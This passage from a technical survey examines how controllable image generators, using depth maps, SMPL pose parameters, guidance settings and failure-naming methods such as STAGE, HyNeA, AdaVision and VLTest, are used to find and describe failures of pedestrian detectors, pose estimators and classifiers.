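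Misplaced boundaries also make occlusion thresholds less precise. If a van is meant to hide six of the pedestrian's ten pixel columns, shifting its edge by up to two pixels puts the actual occlusion anywhere between 40% and 80%. A condition such as "fails above 60% occlusion" could then be off by as much as 20 percentage points.

Testers can reduce these errors by measuring size and occlusion again in the finished image, with a model other than the system under test, and using the measured values in the condition. They can also discard images that deviate too far from the map, but doing so may remove valid images that are just difficult, as with the filter in CNS-Bench. Gen4Seg has the same problem within images, because it ignores pixels where a separate segmentation model's error is more than twice its usual value for that class. People therefore need to inspect a sample of what the filter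 rejects as well as what it keeps.

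## Depth maps and body pose as search parameters

A segmentation map may not show whether a small pedestrian is a distant adult or a nearer child. A depth map does, and also shows the relief of each surface, which helps distinguish a car's front from its back.

Distinguishing the adult from the child requires keeping distances in metres. *Toward Human Understanding with Controllable Synthesis* (Cuevas-Velasquez, Patel and colleagues, 2024) rescales every depth map to run from 0 to 1 before passing it to the generator. After rescaling, a scene spanning 5 to 50 metres from the camera has the same map as a copy twice as large spanning 10 to 100 metres, so a tester who wants to state a distance has to record it separately.

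As with segmentation maps, a search would vary a summary of the depth map, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Distance and viewing angle describe most of a car's geometry, but a person's also depends on how their limbs are bent. In *BodyBridge*, Azer and Flohr (2026) point out that a depth silhouette does not determine where the limbs are, which hand is the left, or which way the person faces.

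### Why one skeleton fits several poses

Many generators accept a drawing of a skeleton, which fixes where each joint appears in the image but not how far away it is. Suppose a forearm is 25 cm long but spans only 15 cm in the picture plane. Ignoring perspective, the wrist is √(25² − 15²) = 20 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 20 cm farther away, and the drawing is the same either way. Each foreshortened limb segment doubles the number of poses that match the drawing. The upper arms, forearms, thighs and shins allow up to 2⁸ = 256 poses, although many of these are impossible because knees and elbows bend only one way.

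A generator has to pick one of the remaining poses. In *Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?*, Kister, Sárándi and colleagues (2024) found that a ControlNet conditioned only on a skeleton often swapped left and right, drew people from behind instead of from the front, or put the wrong foot forward. Adding more joints helps only partly. In *From Text to Pose to Image*, Lee, Wertel and colleagues (2024) used 128 points, including points on the hands and face, and reported that the generated people still never matched the pose perfectly.

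### Pose as joint rotations

SMPL, a widely used 3D body model, avoids the ambiguity by describing the pose in three dimensions. As Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023) explain in *PoseExaminer*, it turns 72 pose numbers and 10 shape numbers into a body surface of 6,890 points. The pose numbers describe 24 rotations, each given by a vector of three numbers whose direction is the axis of rotation and whose length is the angle. One rotation turns the whole body, and the others each turn a joint relative to the body part it is attached to.

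Bending the elbow by 90 degrees therefore takes the same three numbers whether the arm is raised or lowered and whether the person is tall or short. A tester can keep a pose fixed while changing the person, the clothes and the camera. But Azer and Flohr caution that SMPL does not fully represent children, unusual body shapes, carried objects or mobility aids, so a search over its parameters could easily miss a failure on people with crutches.

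### Searches over pose

Searches over pose began with rigid objects. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) placed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, in front of a virtual camera and used six numbers to set each object's position and rotation. The image classifier Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the objects in ordinary views, but for the median object it was right in only about 3% of randomly drawn poses. The object detector YOLOv3 also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified.

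People can state these six numbers as conditions, such as "a bus lying on its side". But the 97% failure rate counts all positions and rotations equally, including upside-down buses, so it is not a failure rate in traffic. Distance also had a large influence. Most correct answers came from objects near the camera, so some of the failures are due to objects appearing small rather than to unusual angles.

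*AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) replaces the renderer with a generative model that rotates, shifts and resizes the object in a single photograph. The model also changes the object's appearance at random, which could cause failures by itself. The search therefore optimises a distribution of poses, because random changes in appearance are unlikely to cause failures across all of them.

Liu and colleagues search over the human body. Their systems under test are pose estimators, which reconstruct a person's SMPL parameters from an image. The search leaves out the hands and the rotation of the whole body, which leaves 63 numbers for 21 joints:

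1. Start 320 search programs at different random poses, and reward them for staying apart so that they find different failures.
2. Let each program look for a pose with a large joint error. At this stage, a model trained on recorded human movement keeps the poses plausible.
3. Around each failing pose, widen the upper and lower limits of one joint at a time, as long as every sampled pose still fails and is physically possible.

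Of the programs, 75% found a failure in PARE, the most robust of four estimators, and 97.5% found one in HMR, the least robust. These percentages measure how easy failures are to find, not how often they occur. Only about 1% of new poses drawn from the finished regions had an average joint error below the 90 mm threshold, so the regions are much stronger evidence than single failing poses. All the images showed an average body facing the camera on a white background, and the regions may have different limits in other scenes. When the search could also place a small object in front of the person, the share of programs that found a failure in PARE rose to 94.5%.

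### When a region of poses has a name

Each of these regions has 126 limits, a minimum and a maximum for each of the 63 numbers. Liu and colleagues measure a region's size by the length of its diagonal, which averages 3.95 radians for PARE and 8.52 for HMR. Dividing by √63 gives a typical width per number of about 28 degrees for PARE and 62 degrees for HMR.

Naming a pose requires rules about joint positions, such as those *PoseScript* (Delmas, Weinzaepfel and colleagues, 2022) uses to describe SMPL poses in words. A knee is "completely bent" if the angle between thigh and shin is at most 45 degrees. A person is "kneeling" if both knees are on the ground and either completely bent or lower than the hips. The rule includes ground contact because someone with completely bent knees could also be squatting. Delmas and colleagues call such thresholds inherently subjective and randomly shift them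 by up to 5 degrees or 5 cm.

The word "kneeling" describes how the hips, knees and ground relate and leaves the arms free, whereas PARE's typical region limits each joint separately, including those in the arms. A width of 28 degrees is close to the 30 degrees that Delmas and colleagues' program labels "partially bent", so describing the region could take a phrase for every joint. People who described single poses for Delmas and colleagues needed about 50 words on average. Given these descriptions, the best retrieval model ranked the right pose in its top ten, out of 1,234 poses, only 63% of the time.

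The average width may hide a simpler structure, though. If a region has narrow limits for the knees and hips and wide ones for everything else, "crouching" might describe it well. To check, a tester could sample poses from the region and count those that people call crouching, then sample crouching poses from outside the region and count those that cause failures. If most of the outside poses also cause failures, the word describes the failure better than the list of angles does. If few of them do, the word is too broad.

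Failures involving body shape were easier to describe. When Liu and colleagues let the programs change the ten shape numbers, every program ended at a very thin or very heavy body. A single quantity, the body's volume divided by its height squared, described these failures.

Testers can also start from a verbal description of a pose. Delmas and colleagues trained a model that generates many 3D poses from one description, so a tester could request "crouching" and count the failures among the results. This would miss any weakness that has no name, and there may be many. Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *PoseSyn* that the poses on which estimators fail can't be grouped neatly into classes, and that simple text prompts don't reproduce them.

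For pedestrian detection, a few named poses already look like good candidates. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that on real images, detectors miss pedestrians significantly more often when their legs are aligned, as they often are when people stand at crossings. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, rendered construction scenes with the same workers upright or in "low poses" such as kneeling and squatting. The low poses reduced the share of workers that a detector found by about 17 percentage points.

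A kneeling worker is also shorter in the image, so pose and size change together. For 130 workers who were clear of other people and the image edges, the gap between standing and low poses was 29 points. Shrinking the standing figures to the same height reduced the gap to 18 points, and enlarging the kneeling ones reduced it to 25. Size therefore explains part of the effect but not most of it. "Low pose" still combines several postures, and counting them separately would show which ones matter.

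### How body depth leaks into clothing

To test such conditions in realistic images, a generator has to follow the pose without letting it affect anything else. Kister and colleagues built one for STAGE, their toolkit for testing pose estimators. It receives three pictures of the same SMPL body:

- a depth map of the body alone
- a semantic rendering, which colours each point by its place on the body so that the left and right hands differ
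- a skeleton drawing

A text prompt describes the person's appearance and the surroundings. Kister and colleagues compared this generator with two ready-made alternatives, a ControlNet for skeletons and the same ControlNet combined with one for depth. They used all three to recreate photographs of people in everyday places from 3DPW, a dataset with known poses.

| Conditions | Pose gap | Pose gap without background | FID |
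|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 32.83 mm | 26.49 mm | 58.8 |
| Skeleton and body depth | 9.19 mm | 8.10 mm | 60.8 |
| STAGE: skeleton, body depth, semantic rendering | 13.11 mm | 9.65 mm | 39.7 |

The pose gap is the difference between a strong pose estimator's error on the generated images and its error on the real ones. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the generated images as a group are from real photographs, and lower is better for both.

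The combined ControlNets did best on the pose gap, but their "pose" control also changed the clothing and background. Their images had flat, bland backgrounds and tight clothing, even when the prompt asked for a long coat. The depth ControlNet was trained on depth maps of whole scenes, in which an empty background probably means a bare wall. The SMPL body model has no clothes, so its depth map places the visible surface at the skin, which leaves no room for a loose coat.

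This leakage makes the pose gap misleading, because people in tight clothes against a blank wall are easy to analyse. Without backgrounds, the combined ControlNets' advantage shrank from 3.9 mm to 1.6 mm, and Kister and colleagues suspect that the simpler clothing explains the rest. The leakage would also distort a test of how an estimator handles coats, because the generator could leave the coats out of the images.

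To reduce the problem, Kister and colleagues trained their generator on body-only depth maps paired with pictures of dressed people in full scenes. They added photographs with only 2D annotations, for which they hid the depth map and the semantic rendering. The lower FID suggests this worked, but FID does not measure leakage directly. A more direct test would repeat one prompt with many poses and count how often the requested coat appears.

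### Combining pose, depth, edges and normals

Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues studied how several control signals work together, including a map of surface normals, the directions in which visible surfaces face. They started with BEDLAM, a collection of computer-rendered people with exactly known poses, and used Stable Diffusion with different ControlNets to repaint the images more realistically. They then trained a pose estimator on each repainted version and measured its error on 3DPW photographs. If repainting moves an arm, the known pose no longer matches the image, and the estimator learns from an incorrect label.

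| Signals during repainting | Error on 3DPW |
|---|---|
| Normals | 115.27 mm |
| Edges | 110.31 mm |
| Skeleton | 108.14 mm |
| Depth | 104.85 mm |
| Depth and skeleton | 105.64 mm |
| Depth, skeleton and edges | 104.82 mm |
| All four | 98.36 mm |
| No repainting | 96.64 mm |

Depth was the best single signal, and adding the skeleton and edges made almost no difference. Then adding normals, which performed worst on their own, reduced the error by 6.5 mm. Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues added the signals from best to worst, so they did not test whether depth and normals alone would do as well as all four.

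The error also depended on the amount of repainting. With all four signals, raising the noise level from 0.3 to 0.9 increased the error from 97.6 to 104.4 mm. The images looked more realistic to people with more noise, but the generator sometimes added a hand or put a face on the back of a head. The error fell below that for the original images only when the team chose the noise level separately for each body part, which gave 95.0 mm.

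Azer and Flohr measured pose fidelity directly in CARLA simulator videos of street scenes that a diffusion model had made more realistic. They counted a joint as correct if it lay within half a torso length of its true position. For pedestrians within 15 metres, the share of correct joints was 60% with a skeleton, 67% with depth, 80% with normals and 81% with a map similar to STAGE's semantic rendering. That map combined with depth produced 27% fewer people facing the wrong way than normals did.

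Normals did well here and badly in the earlier study, probably because Azer and Flohr trained their control network specifically on pedestrians. How well a signal controls the pose therefore depends on the network's training as well as on the information in the signal. For pedestrians more than 30 metres away, only 12% of joints counted as correct even in the original simulator images, so a tester can't use a pose estimator to check whether the generator drew such distant people correctly.

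### STAGE: changing one attribute at a time

Kister and colleagues used their generator to find out which attributes make pose estimators fail when the pose stays the same:

1. Choose a body pose and an everyday base prompt, such as a man in a T-shirt in a city centre on a sunny day.
2. Write a second prompt that differs in one attribute, such as "parka" instead of "T-shirt".
3. Generate both images from the same pose and the same starting noise, which keeps the rest of the picture similar.
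4. Ask a vision-language model whether the attribute is present, and check the pose with OpenPose, a separate 2D pose estimator. Discard the pair if either image fails.
5. Run the estimator under test on both images. For each, take the error of the worst joint after aligning the predicted body with the true one.
6. Count the pose as degraded if this error is more than 50 mm larger with the attribute than without it.

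The percentage of degraded poses measures sensitivity. The average error in the table is the mean over all joints on the base images, before alignment.

| Estimator | Average error | Mean degraded | Clothing | Texture | Indoor places | Outdoor places | Weather and light | Age, gender etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 122.5 mm | 20.7% | 29.1% | 29.3% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 17.4% | 12.9% |
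| PARE | 118.8 mm | 15.3% | 21.7% | 18.4% | 15.8% | 13.3% | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| PyMAF-X | 115.8 mm | 10.2% | 14.6% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| BEDLAM-CLIFF | 113.1 mm | 18.7% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 20.8% | 17.3% | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| SMPLer-X-B32 | 107.0 mm | 13.6% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 13.3% | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| SMPLer-X-H32 | 104.8 mm | 12.7% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 18.6% | 14.4% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
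| HMR 2.0 | 102.4 mm | 10.2% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| NLF-S | 94.0 mm | 18.2% | 22.9% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 17.4% | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| NLF-L | 92.0 mm | 18.5% | 22.6% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 17.3% | 13.5% |

Clothing had the largest effect for most estimators, especially coats and long jackets. Changing only the fabric's pattern (labeled "texture" in the table) also degraded many poses. Average error and mean sensitivity were only weakly related across the nine estimators, with a rank correlation of 0.2. For example, NLF-L had the lowest error, but its share of degraded poses was almost twice that of HMR 2.0.

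Some attribute names don't identify the probable cause of a failure. Restaurants, bars and kitchens were among the hardest indoor places for pose estimators, and Kister and colleagues noticed that tables often covered people's limbs in these scenes. The condition to record may be "legs hidden behind a table". A tester could check this by rating occlusion and adjusting for it, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did for beards.

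The filter also affects the results. Kister and colleagues started with 1,500 poses and kept only those that gave valid images for every attribute in a category, which left 708 for clothing and 370 for weather. The filter probably removed difficult poses more often. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this in a similar filter for construction photographs, which accepted low poses only 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as other poses, depending on how they identified low poses. Filtering with the system under test, as Yang and colleagues do to clean their training data, would remove the failures a tester is looking for.

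Checks based on joint positions can also let bad images through. *PoseDreamer* (2026) notes that anatomical errors go unnoticed if the joints are in the right place. Its generator sometimes drew straight legs as bent, and a few of these mistakes remained after filtering.

### What an attribute with no effect would score

The percentage of degraded poses includes only changes for the worse, so random variation doesn't cancel out. Even with the same starting noise, a new prompt slightly changes the whole image, and the estimator's error goes up or down. Suppose an attribute has no effect and the change in error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 30 mm. The 50 mm threshold is then 1.67 standard deviations above zero, and about 4.8% of poses count as degraded. With a standard deviation of 39 mm, the figure is 10%, as high as the mean for HMR 2.0.

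Kister and colleagues show that their percentages stay stable after the first few hundred poses. This rules out a small sample as the problem, but adding poses does not remove a constant floor of degradation caused by redrawing the picture. That floor may be substantial, because all fabric patterns degraded about the same share of poses, and so did most outdoor places. They conclude that any change of pattern matters, but the same result would appear if redrawing caused most of the degradation.

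The floor may also differ between estimators. NLF-L could score high because its predictions vary more with any redrawing, rather than because it is sensitive to coats or snow. That would still be a weakness, but no attribute name would describe it.

Differences between categories are more informative. HMR 2.0 scored 15.8% for clothing and 5.3% for age, gender and similar attributes. If both categories have the same floor, it can't be much above 5.3%, so roughly 10 points of the clothing score are above the floor. But adding a parka changes more of the picture than changing a person's age, so the floor for clothing may be higher.

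To settle this with a control comparison, the tester would reword the base prompt without changing its meaning, for example from "T-shirt" to "tee", keep the pose and starting noise, and put the pairs through the same filters. The percentage of degraded poses in these pairs would estimate the floor for each pose estimator. A second set, with the same base prompt but new starting noise, would show how much a complete redraw can contribute. For clothing, this set is the stricter comparison.

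Kister and colleagues could count the cases in their existing results where the error falls by more than 50 mm and report them next to the cases where it rises by more than 50 mm. If an attribute has no effect, the two counts should be about equal. The counts should stay separate, because a coat could have a real effect in both directions, by hiding the legs in one pose and making the outline clearer in another.

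## Interpretable control against realistic variation

Redrawing an image changes a vision model's errors even when every named control stays the same. The controls therefore account for only a share of the failures, and the residual noise z accounts for the rest. A tester can increase the controls' share by adding controls that capture real causes. Making the generator's images less varied also increases that share, but the test then covers less of what happens on a road.

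### How much the controls explain

Let Y be 1 if the system under test fails on an image and 0 if it doesn't. Let p(c) be the failure rate at control setting c over all redraws of z. The law of total variance then splits the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p(c)) + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

The explained part, Var(p(c)), measures how much the failure rate differs between settings. The residual part, E[p(c)(1 − p(c))], is the average variation within a setting, when only z changes. For the four groups in the invented 1,000-image example, the calculation looks like this:

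| Group | Share of images | Failure rate | Explained part | Residual part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun with dark clothing | 4% | 65.0% | 0.0139 | 0.0091 |
| Low sun only | 6% | 6.7% | 0.0000 | 0.0037 |
| Dark clothing only | 20% | 4.0% | 0.0001 | 0.0077 |
| Neither | 70% | 3.1% | 0.0006 | 0.0213 |
| All images | 100% | 6.0% | 0.0146 | 0.0418 |

The two controls explain 0.0146 of a total variance of 0.0564, or about 26%. Low sun alone would explain 11% and dark clothing alone 4%. Together they explain more than the sum of their separate shares because the failures are concentrated in images with both features.

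The share depends on how often the tester draws each setting. With equal numbers of images in all four groups, the same two controls would explain 43%, even though the detector and generator are the same. Shares can therefore be compared only between tests with the same mix of settings.

A triggering condition can also be useful when its share is low. A failure rate of 65% is a strong result even if the condition covers only 4% of the images. About half of the residual comes from images with neither feature, mainly because there are so many of them.

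### When another control helps

If the failure rates are known exactly, adding a control cannot reduce the explained share, because it only divides the images into finer groups. But the share grows only if the failure rates in the new groups differ, which requires the generator to follow the control. Suppose that half of the images meant to show both low sun and dark clothing show neither. The failure rate for the group meant to show both then drops from 65% to about 34%, and the explained share for all 1,000 images falls from 26% to 8%.

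Leakage can increase the share for the wrong reason, because the calculation counts a control's side effects as part of its effect.

Small samples also inflate the share of variance attributed to the controls. Even if the controls have no real effect, estimated failure rates differ between settings by chance. With n images per setting, the controls then appear to explain about 1/n of the variance, or around 10% for ten images.

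The share of variance explained by the controls also rises if the residual variation shrinks. A generator might, for example, always draw the most typical image for each setting. If the detector then misses the pedestrian in the image of low sun and dark clothing but finds her in the images for the other three settings, the controls explain 100% of the variance. The 34 failures outside that group no longer appear, including the 22 that could have led the tester to an unknown condition.

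### How control reduces variety

Real generators lose less variety, but the loss can still be large. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) tested a ResNet-50 classifier on real and generated images. The classifier failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in real ImageNet photographs, but on only 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93% in images that the text-to-image model Imagen generated from simple prompts. Wiles et al. suspect that the generator produces more typical images. Label errors in the photographs may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

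One cause of lost variety is classifier-free guidance, which makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for combining them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

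At s = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. At s = 7.5, the model moves 7.5 times as far in the prompt's direction. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) plots generated samples and shows that guidance removes outliers and concentrates the samples in the centre of the distribution. Many outliers are bad images, but an outlier can also be a realistic image of something rare, such as a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

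*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising the guidance weight in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover. The increase also lowered the Vendi Score, an estimate of how many distinct images a set effectively contains. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the technique, had already noted that users must decide whether a loss of diversity is acceptable. An illustrator may well accept the loss, but it matters more to a tester looking for failures, because failures are more common in unusual images.

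*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) mentions a related method that discards generated images if an ImageNet classifier can't recognise them well. Like the filter in CNS-Bench, this can remove images that are valid but difficult.

StyleGAN has a similar setting called truncation, which moves a random code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1

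Suppose a failure occurs only when the code lies more than 2 standard deviations from the average in one direction, and the codes are normally distributed along that direction. Random draws then reach the failure 2.3% of the time. With truncation at ψ = 0.7, the original code has to lie more than 2.86 standard deviations out, which happens 0.2% of the time. If the tester truncates the starting code and then moves along a named direction at full strength, the control keeps its range while the residual variation shrinks.

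Longer prompts also reduce variety, even in things they don't mention. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words, written with the help of a language model. The researchers generated six images from a prompt's first sentence, from its first three sentences and from the whole text. Longer versions gave lower Vendi Scores in all four generators. Some of this is intended, because a prompt that specifies the light should produce less variety in it. But hairstyles and backgrounds also became more alike when the prompt didn't specify them.

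With the full prompts, the generator that followed its instructions best was also the least varied:

| Generator | Fidelity to prompt | Vendi Score, Inception features | Vendi Score, DINO features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Large | 76.2% | 2.14 | 1.92 |
| CogView4 | 80.4% | 1.93 | 1.50 |
| Flux.1-Krea-Dev | 83.9% | 1.92 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-Image | 86.6% | 1.73 | 1.32 |

A Vendi Score of 1 means that all the images have the same features. Four generators are too few to establish a general rule, but changing the settings of a single generator shows the same trade-off. Ruan and colleagues' method, PromptMoG, replaces a prompt's numerical code with a random nearby one. For Qwen-Image, this raised the DINO score from 1.32 to 1.49 and lowered fidelity to 84.8%. An older method that adds more noise reached a score of 2.58, but fidelity fell to 75.5%. A tester who uses either method to get more variety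 therefore also gets more invalid test images.

Map and pose controls are also limited by their training data. A ControlNet learns from images paired with control signals, and Weissl and colleagues object that its tests can't go beyond what those pairs cover. If none of the pairs shows a person on crutches, a pose control may not produce one, whatever skeleton the tester supplies. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) gives indirect evidence that varied conditions matter, because vision models trained on generated images improved with more diverse prompts and layouts. Combining the two improved the detection score by up to 177% over real data alone. These results measure how useful the images are for training, and a test set may have different requirements.

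Separating factors that occur together in the world causes a different problem, because it adds combinations that are rare in practice. Suppose a tester sets rain and road wetness independently, with equal numbers of images for all four combinations. The detector fails on 40% of the images with rain on a dry road and on 5% of the others. The two controls explain about 19% of the variance in failures. On real roads, rain on a dry surface almost never occurs, and without that combination the controls explain none of the variance. The tester should therefore weight each combination by how often it occurs in traffic before deciding which condition matters.

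### HyperNet-Adaptation

Weissl and colleagues avoid the dependence on paired data by giving up named controls. Their method, HyperNet-Adaptation or HyNeA, keeps ControlNet's structure, in which a trainable copy of some blocks steers a frozen diffusion model. But it trains the copy separately for each test case:

1. Generate an image from random noise and run the system under test on it.
2. Feed the system's prediction into the trainable copy, in place of a map or pose.
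3. Generate the image again. Compute a loss that grows with the pixel difference from the original and with the distance of the system's output from a chosen wrong answer.
4. Trace this loss back through all the denoising steps and adjust the copy's weights.
5. Repeat until the system gives a wrong answer.

On ten ImageNet classes, HyNeA changed the prediction in every test case for all three classifiers. It needed about 17 to 25 classifier evaluations per test on average, while Mimicry, the StyleGAN search that mixes two codes, needed about 2,500. People rated the realism of HyNeA's images at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mimicry scored 0.39, and GIFTbench, an evolutionary search with a diffusion model, scored 0.44. On street scenes, HyNeA changed all five of YOLOv8's most confident detections in every test case, while GIFTbench changed 72% of them.

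These success rates count changed predictions, some of which may be correct. People still recognised the original ImageNet class in only 79% of HyNeA's images, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench. That leaves about a fifth of HyNeA's test cases in doubt. Nobody rated the street scenes. Weissl and colleagues counted an original street scene as valid if YOLOv8, the system under test, detected the requested object.

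Paired data also limits the street test. Its generator uses a segmentation ControlNet with maps from the KITTI driving dataset, so the layouts can vary only as much as those maps and the ControlNet's training allow.

HyNeA's results suggest that a failing image exists close to almost any starting image. They do not give a failure rate p(c), because the method searches for failing images and has no setting c to hold fixed.

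### Naming failures after the search

A good argument for unrestricted search is that it can find failures nobody expected, whereas a list of named controls contains only what somebody thought of. If people or programs could reliably name these failures afterwards, testers wouldn't need nameable controls during the search.

Wiles and colleagues built a procedure that also tests the name:

1. Generate many images of one class from a simple prompt and record the classifier's failure rate.
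2. Group the failures by the wrong answer and by visual similarity.
3. Have a captioning model describe each group in a few short sentences.
4. Generate new images from the description and measure the failure rate again.
5. Shorten the description, for example by dropping adjectives, and keep the version that still causes failures.

Steps 4 and 5 make this much stronger than captioning alone, because they count successes as well as failures on new images. The table shows what the procedure found for three classes:

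| Class | Description found | Failure rate, simple prompt | Failure rate, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% |

Some specific errors increased far more. The classifier mistook a fly for a bee about 500 times as often when the prompt put the fly on a flower. Anyone can look for a fly on a flower, so the description is a good candidate for a triggering condition.

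However, most images that fit the descriptions still cause no failure. The flower prompt's failure rate is almost nine times as high as the simple fly prompt's, but if each prompt supplied half of a test set, the flower would explain only about 1.5% of the variance in failures. The descriptions still leave out most of what determines whether a particular fly image causes a failure.

Wiles and colleagues repeated the comparison on real photographs from Google Image Search, with 30 images for each search phrase. The number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to two with the flower, and crayfish classified as chain-link fences rose from zero to four with the net. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the numbers are so small that either could be due to chance.

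The procedure can also miss a strong condition if the generator rarely draws it. For Persian cats, the program found the green background. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a cat walking in the snow, the failure rate was 8.15%, over twelve times as high. A tester with a control named "snow" could have found this directly. The generator may also draw a rare situation too often. An estimated one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9 of 100 generated crayfish were blue.

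Captions are less reliable when researchers don't test them on new images. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept a car or truck unchanged and used a diffusion model to repaint everything around it. At each denoising step, they used the detector's gradient to push the surroundings towards a failure, and 6.58% of the generated images caused one. They then gave GPT-4o each image with a heat map of the regions that had influenced the detector, and it wrote a caption explaining what might have gone wrong.

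The captions described the picture and the heat map correctly for 99% of the car images, but their accounts of the detector's errors were correct for only 39% of the images that caused failures and 17% of those that did not. GPT-4o's input did not include what the detector had reported, which partly explains the false alarms.

Zarei and colleagues also inspected the images and found that the detector often missed cars in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain, and often mistook a car for a truck when part of the road was visible behind the car's roof. The second observation is specific enough to test with a few hundred new images, half of them with the road visible behind the roof. The researchers changed the car's colour or the season in some images and found that the failures persisted, but they left systematic tests of the suspected causes to future work.

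### A person in the search

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that involves a person throughout the search for failures. The person types a phrase such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching photographs among five billion images from the web. The person marks where the system under test passed or failed. AdaVision then combines CLIP's embedding of the phrase with its embeddings of some of the failures to find more photographs. A language model suggests further phrases based on those that led to many failures.

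Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that groups a model's errors and captions each group automatically. Both methods proposed 30 descriptions for six kinds of object. For each description, a researcher checked up to 50 matching photographs, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen.

| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
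|---|---|---|
| Simple phrase ("a photo of" the object) | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, with two captioning methods | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's failure rates were two to four times as high as Domino's. The table excludes 62% of Domino's captions with one captioning method and 33% with the other, because they made no sense or left out the object. Some of the remaining captions were not useful either. For example, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is clear, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of matching photographs.

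The failure rates don't apply to traffic, because CLIP ranks photographs by how well they fit a phrase, not by how common such scenes are. But the photographs are real, so a generator can't have caused the errors. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, a finding that already reads like a triggering condition.

AdaVision also shows that naming can happen during the search. Users start with a phrase, see where it is too broad, and change it as they search. Gao and colleagues note that an image generator could replace the photograph collection, which would make the phrase a named control.

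### How well people name groups of errors

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can name groups of errors correctly. They ran Domino and a similar program, PlaneSpot, on the errors of an object detection model. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and described where the model did badly. For comparison, some of the groups were random samples of errors.

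The researchers then looked for new photographs that matched each description and found enough for 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the new photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
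| All groups | 51% |

Domino's groups helped people significantly more than random errors did, but the difference between PlaneSpot's groups and random errors could be due to chance. Groups that looked uniform weren't a better guide. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all of the two programs' groups.

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs are built to pick out groups of images on which the model makes many errors. If a model fails on 15 of 500 photographs of trains in snow, a program may show those 15 together. "Trains in snow" would describe the group accurately, even though the model handles 97% of such photographs correctly.

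People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. Two safety engineers could therefore record different triggering conditions for the same failures.

Domino does better in Johnson and colleagues' study than in Gao and colleagues' comparison, but the studies addressed different questions. Johnson and colleagues had people write the descriptions and tested a fairly weak model, whereas Gao and colleagues evaluated automatic captions for stronger models. Gao and colleagues argue that grouping errors gets harder as models improve, because the few remaining errors may have little in common.

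### VLTest: edits without names

Recent test programs still search for failures with edits that nobody can name. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) looks for failures of vision-language models that appear only when both the image and the text change. It compresses an image into a 32-by-32 grid in which each cell holds one of 8,192 codes for visual patterns. It then takes the 15 codes that occur most often in the image, replaces each with another code wherever it appears, and turns the grid back into an image. The setting that controls the edit is a rank in a list of similar codes, and the same rank can have different effects in different images. In one case, the edit changed the shade and texture of a tennis court.

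VLTest is much more careful in identifying what causes a failure than in naming the cause. It pairs an image edit with a text edit and tests four inputs: the original, each edit alone, and both together. All the original images go through the same compression, so compression traces can't explain a difference between the four. A separate model checks whether the correct answer is unchanged. On the six task-specific models in the main experiment, 81.7% of the apparent failures passed this check, and in most of the others the edit had changed the correct answer.

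The team also asked whether two edits amplify each other or simply add up. They measure the margin by which a model prefers the right answer to the wrong one and predict the margin after both edits:

predicted margin = margin with image edit + margin with text edit − original margin

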